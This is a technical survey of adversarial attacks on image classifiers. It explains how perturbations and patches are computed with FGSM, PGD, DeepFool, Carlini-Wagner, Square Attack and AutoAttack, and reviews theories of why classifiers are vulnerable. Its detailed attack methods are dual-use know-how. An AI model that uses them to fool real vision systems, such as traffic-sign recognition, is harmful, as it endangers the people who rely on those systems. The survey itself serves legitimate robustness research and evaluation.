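# Adversarial Image Perturbations and Universal Adversarial Patches

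## What is an adversarial image?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer vision model gets it wrong. The alteration doesn't change the correct answer, so a person looking at an altered picture of a bus still sees a bus. It is usually either a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture or a visible patch that covers a small part of it. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), counted more than 11,000 papers published in that field between 2021 and July 2024.

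### The ostrich experiment

Much of the work on adversarial images goes back to an experiment with AlexNet, a deep neural network that was then among the best image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and added to each one a faint pattern computed for that photograph. AlexNet then labeled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The altered photographs looked like the originals to a human eye, and the figure shows the differences magnified tenfold.

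They measured the distortion as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. Over 64 examples it averaged 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and on that scale the typical change was less than 2. They report that they picked the examples at random and discarded none afterwards, which makes it less likely that the result came from a few lucky pictures.

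*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts that a research group wanted to see which features a network relies on, with no intention of attacking it. The group searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected the search to change the background or the shape of the object, but the change it found was nearly invisible.

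Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. Szegedy and colleagues compared computed changes with random noise on small networks that read handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, computed changes with an average distortion of 0.058 produced errors on every digit in the training set, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced none. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half of them were still classified correctly.

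To find that direction, the group posed an optimisation problem. Let x be the original image, written as a list of n pixel values, f(x) the label that the classifier assigns to it, l the label the attacker wants, and r the change. The problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

In words: find the smallest change that produces label l, and keep every pixel value within its legal range so that the result is still an image. (The symbol r was theirs. Later work mostly writes the perturbation as δ.) For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly. One obstacle is that f jumps from one label to another, so a search that has not yet reached "ostrich" gets no hint of whether it is coming closer. The group therefore replaced the condition on the label with a smooth penalty:

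minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in label l, and the constant c sets how heavily distortion weighs against it. They solved this second problem with a version of L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, that keeps pixel values within their limits, and they used a line search to find a value of c that produced label l. If the loss were convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, this method would find the true minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the ostrich pictures show that a distortion of about 0.0065 is enough on average, but a smaller one might also work.

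### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, 150,528 values in all. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function, and ends with one score, or logit, for each label it can give. AlexNet has 1,000 labels. A function called softmax turns the scores Z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

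p_c = exp(Z_c) / Σ_j exp(Z_j).

Researchers usually read p_c as the probability of label c given the image, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. The exponential makes the probabilities sensitive to the scores. If one label scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 7.4 times as probable.

The loss measures how badly the output fits a given label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to label y. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over many images.

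The gradient used to adjust the weights during training is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope shows whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes these slopes, can also compute slopes for the pixel values. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes these as ∇ₓL(x, y). An attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves the pixel values along those slopes. Gradient methods differ in how far they move the pixel values and in how many steps.

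### Measuring a small change

Researchers limit the size of the change to an image because it is hard to write a formula for whether a person would notice it. Wiyatno and colleagues give the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example if d(x′, x) < ε and the model predicts different labels for x′ and x. The function d measures distance, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on images uses one of two distance measures.

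- The L∞ norm of a perturbation δ is its largest single entry, max |δᵢ|. A budget under L∞ limits each pixel value separately and does not care how many of them change.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). A budget under L2 limits the total, which the attacker may spread thinly or concentrate.

A common L∞ budget is 8/255. An attacker can then change a colour value stored as 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A value stored as 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because no value can fall below zero. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is about 0.031, or roughly 3% of the distance between black and white.

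The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 12.2. An L2 budget of 12.2 would also let the attacker turn a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white and leave the rest of the picture untouched. That square would be plainly visible, and an L∞ budget of 8/255 would forbid it. A figure such as "ε = 8/255" therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale, and neither norm directly measures what a person sees. Wiyatno and colleagues use a separate word, "inconspicuous", for changes that people can see but would not find suspicious.

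### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label. The ostrich experiment was targeted. In terms of the loss, an untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen one. The difference affects how one should read a success rate. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the photo collection on which AlexNet learned its labels, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack that turns one wolf-like dog into the other counts as a success, though it would rarely do harm. (Readers of the older security literature should also know that "targeted" there often means an attack on a particular user or sample. Biggio and Roli write "error-specific" and "error-generic" to avoid the clash.)

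Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must use the model's outputs on chosen queries or a surrogate model, a stand-in whose weights are available. NIST also recognises cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. As Biggio and Roli note, even a black-box attacker targeting an image classifier knows roughly what the classifier is for, what sort of pictures it was trained on, and that its inputs are pixels.

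Adversarial perturbations and patches are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The two are easy to confuse when the attack uses a visible mark. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained model gives a wrong label whenever the pattern appears. A stop sign with that pattern on a sticker may look exactly like one with an adversarial patch, but the sticker works only if the attacker has already corrupted the model, which the patch does not require.

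### Two forms of attack

The perturbation in the ostrich experiment is an addition:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Every pixel may change, and none may change much. An adversarial patch is a replacement:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Here m is a mask, a list as long as the image with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else, and p is the pattern. The multiplication is value by value, so the original picture stays the same where the mask is 0 and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The attacker can choose any colours for the pattern.

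Rewriting the second formula as x′ = x + m·(p − x) shows that a patch is also a kind of perturbation, with δ = m·(p − x). A faint perturbation is limited in how large the change can be, while a patch is limited in where the change can be made. An attacker who controls a square of 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224, about 5% of its area, can set 7,500 colour values freely but cannot change the other 143,028. Biggio and Roli express the same restriction in optimisation terms by giving each pixel value a lower and an upper bound and setting both to the original value outside the chosen region. They mention its use in attacks on real objects, where an attacker can alter the object but not the background.

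The two attacks also require different kinds of access. To add δ, an attacker normally has to know the image x for which δ was computed and be able to alter the image file or the signal between the camera and the model. The patch p need not depend on x, so an attacker can print it and place it in a scene they have never photographed, but people can see it. A patch also has to be small or sit to one side of the object to count as adversarial, because a pattern that hides the whole object changes the correct answer.

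### Before deep networks

NIST credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples", but attacks of this kind are older. In the early 2000s, spammers evaded learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this mathematically, as a search for the lowest-cost set of edits that makes a message pass as legitimate. Szegedy's group would pose a problem of the same form nine years later, but minimizing the size of the change instead of its cost. In a test on 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter rebuilt to account for the added words missed 93, under the generous assumption that its designers knew the spammer's costs and strategy. The spammer was also assumed to know everything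 about the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called such complete knowledge unrealistic and asked how an attacker might learn enough about a hidden filter to defeat it.

These early filters were linear, meaning that each word added or subtracted a fixed amount of evidence. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, and Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study in which the strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published the same year as that study, described an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's own score, which works on both linear and nonlinear models. In a demonstration on images, the attack made a linear classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7. On PDF files, where the attack could only add content,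 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get malware past a linear classifier. Nonlinear classifiers took more additions, and neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but only because their score was so flat in places that the search had no slope to follow. When the group added a term that pulled each file towards the features of legitimate ones, the search could continue and evasion became far more frequent.

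Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance from the original and looked for the most confident error within it, because a designer can stop an attack that barely crosses the decision threshold by shifting the threshold a little.

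## How is an imperceptible perturbation computed?

Later attacks divide in the same way. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit ε, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. All four use the model's gradient, but a black-box attacker, who cannot compute it, can still find a perturbation by trial and error.

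### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a picture has four pixels, and a classifier labels it "bus" when the score w·x − 0.6 is positive. The weights w are (2, −1, 3, −2) and every pixel is 0.5, so w·x is 1 and the score is 0.4. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, and brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. To lower the score most, the attacker changes each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, regardless of the other pixels. The picture becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), and the score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8 to −0.4, so the classifier no longer labels the picture "bus".

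A pixel's weight determines how much moving the pixel changes the score, but not how far the attacker should move it. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, only two push the score below zero.

A neural network is not linear, but very close to a given image its loss behaves almost as if it were:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(x, y).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated this approximation as exact. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make δ·∇ₓL as large as possible with no entry of δ larger than ε. That is the four-pixel problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights and the loss going up instead of the score going down. The solution is

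δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one pass of backpropagation. The attacker then clips any pixel value outside the legal range, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and subtracts its sign instead of adding it.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, figures that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces. The budget was ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet's pixel scale, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image file can record.

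Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25. That is a large budget, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. A maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM involves no approximation and finds the worst perturbation the budget allows. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it.

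On a deep network, the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate on ImageNet under FGSM of roughly 63 to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so a budget sixteen times larger made little difference. FGSM is fast, so it suits work that needs many adversarial examples, such as adversarial training, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes.

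### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is to take many short steps and compute the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the usual way to test a network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works as follows under an L∞ budget:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by moving each pixel value a random amount of at most ε.
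2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that is now more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the legal range returns to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

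Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection. Consider a colour value stored as 120 under a budget of 8 levels, with steps of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient keeps pushing it up, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. Under an L2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too long.

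The extra steps matter most against a network trained to resist attack. One such network classified 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by more than ten points. Restarts also strengthened the attack. On a similarly trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start, 90.4% after 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The last attack needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

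The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so the search could stop at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. PGD is still the natural choice for measuring accuracy at a stated budget, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that it can badly overestimate robustness when the step size is wrong or the cross-entropy loss gives no useful gradient.

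### DeepFool

DeepFool needs no budget, because it estimates how far an image is from the nearest wrong answer. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the two answers is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is straight along the weights:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²)·w.

In the four-pixel example, f(x) is 0.4 and ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 18, so DeepFool's perturbation r is about (−0.044, 0.022, −0.067, 0.044), with an L2 norm of 0.094. The sign method reaches the same boundary by moving every pixel by 0.05. Its perturbation has a larger L2 norm (0.1) but a smaller L∞ norm (0.05 compared with 0.067), because DeepFool minimizes L2 and the sign method minimizes L∞.

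*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats this calculation for a neural network. At each step, the algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to where that approximation puts the boundary, stopping when the label changes. With more than two labels there are several boundaries, so it estimates the distance to each and steps towards the closest. The estimate for each wrong label is the gap between that label's score and the original label's score, divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The search tends to end exactly on a boundary, so the algorithm then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across.

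On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, against 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap arose because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so easy images were perturbed far more than necessary. The comparison with L-BFGS, the method used in the ostrich experiment, is fairer. On one CIFAR-10 network the two methods found perturbations of 2.3% and 2.4%, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS more than 50.

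DeepFool takes the step that looks shortest at each iteration, so it may miss a smaller perturbation overall. Its standard form is also untargeted. It is most useful for quickly estimating how close a classifier's boundaries lie to each of many images.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the formulation of the ostrich experiment, which trades the size of the perturbation against a loss, and asked which loss works best. Their L2 attack solves

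minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where, for a target label t,

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z again stands for the raw scores, so f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. If "bus" scores 9 and the target, "ostrich", scores 4, f is 5. When the two scores are equal, f is zero. With κ = 0, lowering f further brings no benefit, so the attack then works only on making δ smaller. With a larger κ, the attack continues to raise the target's score relative to the others until it leads by κ. The model's error is then more confident, and the image is more likely to fool other models too.

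The loss uses raw scores because softmax can make the gradient very small. When a classifier is very sure of the original label, the target's probability is close to zero and hardly changes. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the original image, but about one half near the adversarial one. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large later, when the perturbation's size has almost no effect on the search. The target's raw score changes almost linearly between the two images, so a single c works throughout. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, the average L2 distortion was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the raw-score loss.

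The attacker still has to find c. In one MNIST test, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. When they compared losses, they used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. To keep pixels in range without clipping, they write each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and optimise v.

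The perturbations can be so small that saving the image to a file erases them. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, the untargeted version of the attack produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Spread evenly over all 268,203 colour values, a perturbation of 0.32 would change each by less than a sixth of one brightness level, and rounding to whole levels would erase it. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the result and, if rounding has broken the attack, repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They report success rates only for images on which the attack still works after this step.

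The Carlini-Wagner attack also reliably produces a chosen label. With random targets on Inception v3, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time regardless of the perturbation budget, an iterated version of FGSM 99%, and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner 100%, with the largest change to any pixel value averaging 0.006. Carlini-Wagner was usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but it never took more than a few minutes per image. Researchers choose it when they want the smallest perturbation or a particular wrong label and can accept the longer running time.

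### Attacks without gradients

Without a surrogate model, a black-box attacker must rely only on the target model's outputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating a single gradient one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries. Early attacks reduced the number of queries by sampling random directions or by searching a smaller space of changes.

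Instead of estimating gradients, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the image and keeps each one only if it reduces the correct label's lead in score over the strongest wrong label. Under an L∞ budget, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per channel. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, they start at 50 pixels a side and end at 3 after 8,000 tries.

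On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries each, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the failure rate was 0.0%. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 73 on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. The networks had no defence, the attack was untargeted, and ε was about 1.6 times the common 8/255.

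Much of the efficiency comes from the square shape of the change. When the group scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339. Their explanation is that the first layer of such a network passes small square filters over the picture, and a square patch completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

Square Attack is useful even to a tester who has the weights, because gradients can be unreliable. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient is too flat or erratic to guide an attack to them, as with the flat scores that stalled Biggio's group. On an MNIST network with this problem, under an L2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

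Some systems return only a label, so the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label changes. Starting with one picture that the model classifies correctly and an altered one that it gets wrong, the attacker can test the blend halfway between them, see which side of the boundary it falls on, and keep halving the gap. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes HopSkipJump as combining this kind of binary search with an estimate of the gradient's direction. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, attacks that look for the smallest perturbation in this way need many more queries than attacks with a fixed limit on perturbation size.

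### AutoAttack

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a network is robust, since the tester may have picked a poor step size or an unsuitable loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take those choices away from the tester. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them changes the label:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps from one start.
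- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack which, like DeepFool, works with linear approximations of the boundary, aimed at the same number of labels.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the full range of allowed perturbations, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks.

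The second loss deals with networks whose scores are very large. If a network's top three scores are 900, 400 and 200, softmax gives the first label a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. The difference of logits ratio is

DLR = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z_y is the score of the correct label, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For 900, 400 and 200 it is −500/700, or about −0.71, and for 9, 4 and 2 it is the same. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged, and it leaves this loss unchanged too. (The raw-score loss of Carlini and Wagner doesn't have that property.)

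Each of the four attacks can fail where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples. The two Auto-PGD attacks cut the network's accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Counting an image as an error if any of the attacks succeeded on it lowered the accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the network's designers had reported. For networks that behave randomly, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and leave out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can make the network classify them correctly again.

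AutoAttack soon became the standard test. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences, because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find.

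## Why does a change people barely notice fool an accurate classifier?

Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not settled on one. Any explanation has to account for why nearly every image has an adversarial example close to it, yet random noise of the same size almost never produces one.

### Rare pockets

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues offered the first explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets in the space of possible images. A test image almost never falls in one of these pockets, but they are scattered so densely that one lies near virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line even though there is one arbitrarily close to every point. If so, a classifier could score well on ordinary test images and still be fooled by a small change to almost any of them.

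The group also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a difference between two inputs. The limit was 2.75 for the first layer and between 3 and 11 for the other seven, and the eight limits multiply to about 790,000. Limits this high allow for adversarial examples, which low limits would have ruled out, but they don't prove that such examples exist, because real images may never come near the limit.

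Perturbations computed for one network can also fool another trained on different data, which would be unlikely if the pockets were accidents of one network's training. Szegedy's group split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They computed perturbations for the first network, scaled them up to a distortion of 0.1 and tested the second network on the altered digits. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues then traced a network's scores along the line that the fast gradient sign method follows away from a digit. In the example they plotted, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

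### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause is much simpler, and that even a linear classifier has the problem if its input is large enough. With n input values, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the sign step from the four-pixel example changes the score by

ε·m·n.

The budget for each pixel stays the same as the picture grows, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. In a photograph with 150,528 colour values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 4/255 make each value contribute only about 0.00016, but the total is

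150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random plus and minus terms typically has the size of √n terms, and √150,528 is about 388, so the score typically moves by

388 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06.

Both perturbations change every colour value by four brightness levels, and they have the same size under both norms. The aligned one has 388 times the effect. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same weights and budget would give an aligned change of only 0.48. (The calculation assumes that weights stay the same size as pictures grow. If they shrink, both changes shrink with them, but the ratio between the two is still √n.)

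Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same sum to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Their main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method. They also tested a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear and gives a confident answer only near a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for their maxout network. Such networks generalise poorly, so they were never a practical replacement.

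Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions and bends where two regions meet. On the strictest reading of the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). They calculated every point where the straight line between the two images crosses between regions, and found many crossings. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the adversarial direction had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random direction. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

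They also found that networks trained on adversarial examples had up to five times fewer regions along such lines. A network that resists attack is therefore more linear near its training images, the opposite of what one would expect from the claim that networks are "too linear".

These measurements refute the strict reading, but they are weaker evidence against the arithmetic. An attack only needs its many small effects to add up to a large one, and they can do so even if the gradient changes considerably between the original image and the perturbed one. The sum doesn't explain why the weights are so easy to exploit. Two networks with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in robustness depending on how they were trained, so the number of inputs cannot be the whole cause.

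### Geometry in many dimensions

A third explanation attributes the errors to the geometry of the data, whatever model is used. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

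The reason is that in many dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. To keep those errors as far as possible from everything else, one would gather them into a cap around a pole. Even that cap has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, so most points are near its edge. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

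Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the accuracy, n the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million it is about 0.21. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the distance.

The bound applies only to a classifier that makes errors, and the spheres can be separated without any. A network with a quadratic layer, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the spheres, by a different method. When Gilmer's group limited the quadratic network to a million training points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were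 outside the range a perfect classifier needs. The errors in the coefficients cancelled out for a typical point, but an attacker could choose a point where they did not. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. When the group continued training from a perfect solution, the average loss kept improving, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random member of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

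1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the highest density the class reaches. If the class is spread evenly over half of all possible images, U is 2, and for ε = 1 the probability is 99.94%. That would be alarming, since the common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 12.2.

But photographs are not spread out like that. Suppose a class filled a smaller cube evenly, with each colour value restricted to half its range. For 150,528 values, U would be 2 to the power 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129. Real photographs are likely to be even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The guarantee is also weak under L∞, the norm that most attacks use. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a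 book-length theory of deep learning, also concludes that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

A limit on robustness that holds for every classifier should also hold for people, and *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) applies such limits to human vision. Yet people easily recognize images that fool a network when each pixel has changed by at most 8/255 of its range. Either geometry allows classifiers that are much more robust to changes of that size, or people would also misclassify some slightly changed images that attacks on networks don't find.

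### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the errors to patterns in the training images that predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network can learn these patterns because training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people use it. On this account, a perturbation that makes a network mistake a dog for a cat adds real but fragile evidence of a cat.

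Their central experiment took a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label at random, such as "cat". They ran a targeted attack until a network classified the picture as a cat, then saved the altered picture with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so almost every picture looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. According to Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, the new network was right up to 63.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

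Pictures of dogs carried all ten labels, so the network must have learned this from the perturbations, not the visible objects. In a stricter version of the experiment, every dog picture had the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible shapes would do worse than chance on normal pictures. Accuracy was lower than in the first version but still far above chance.

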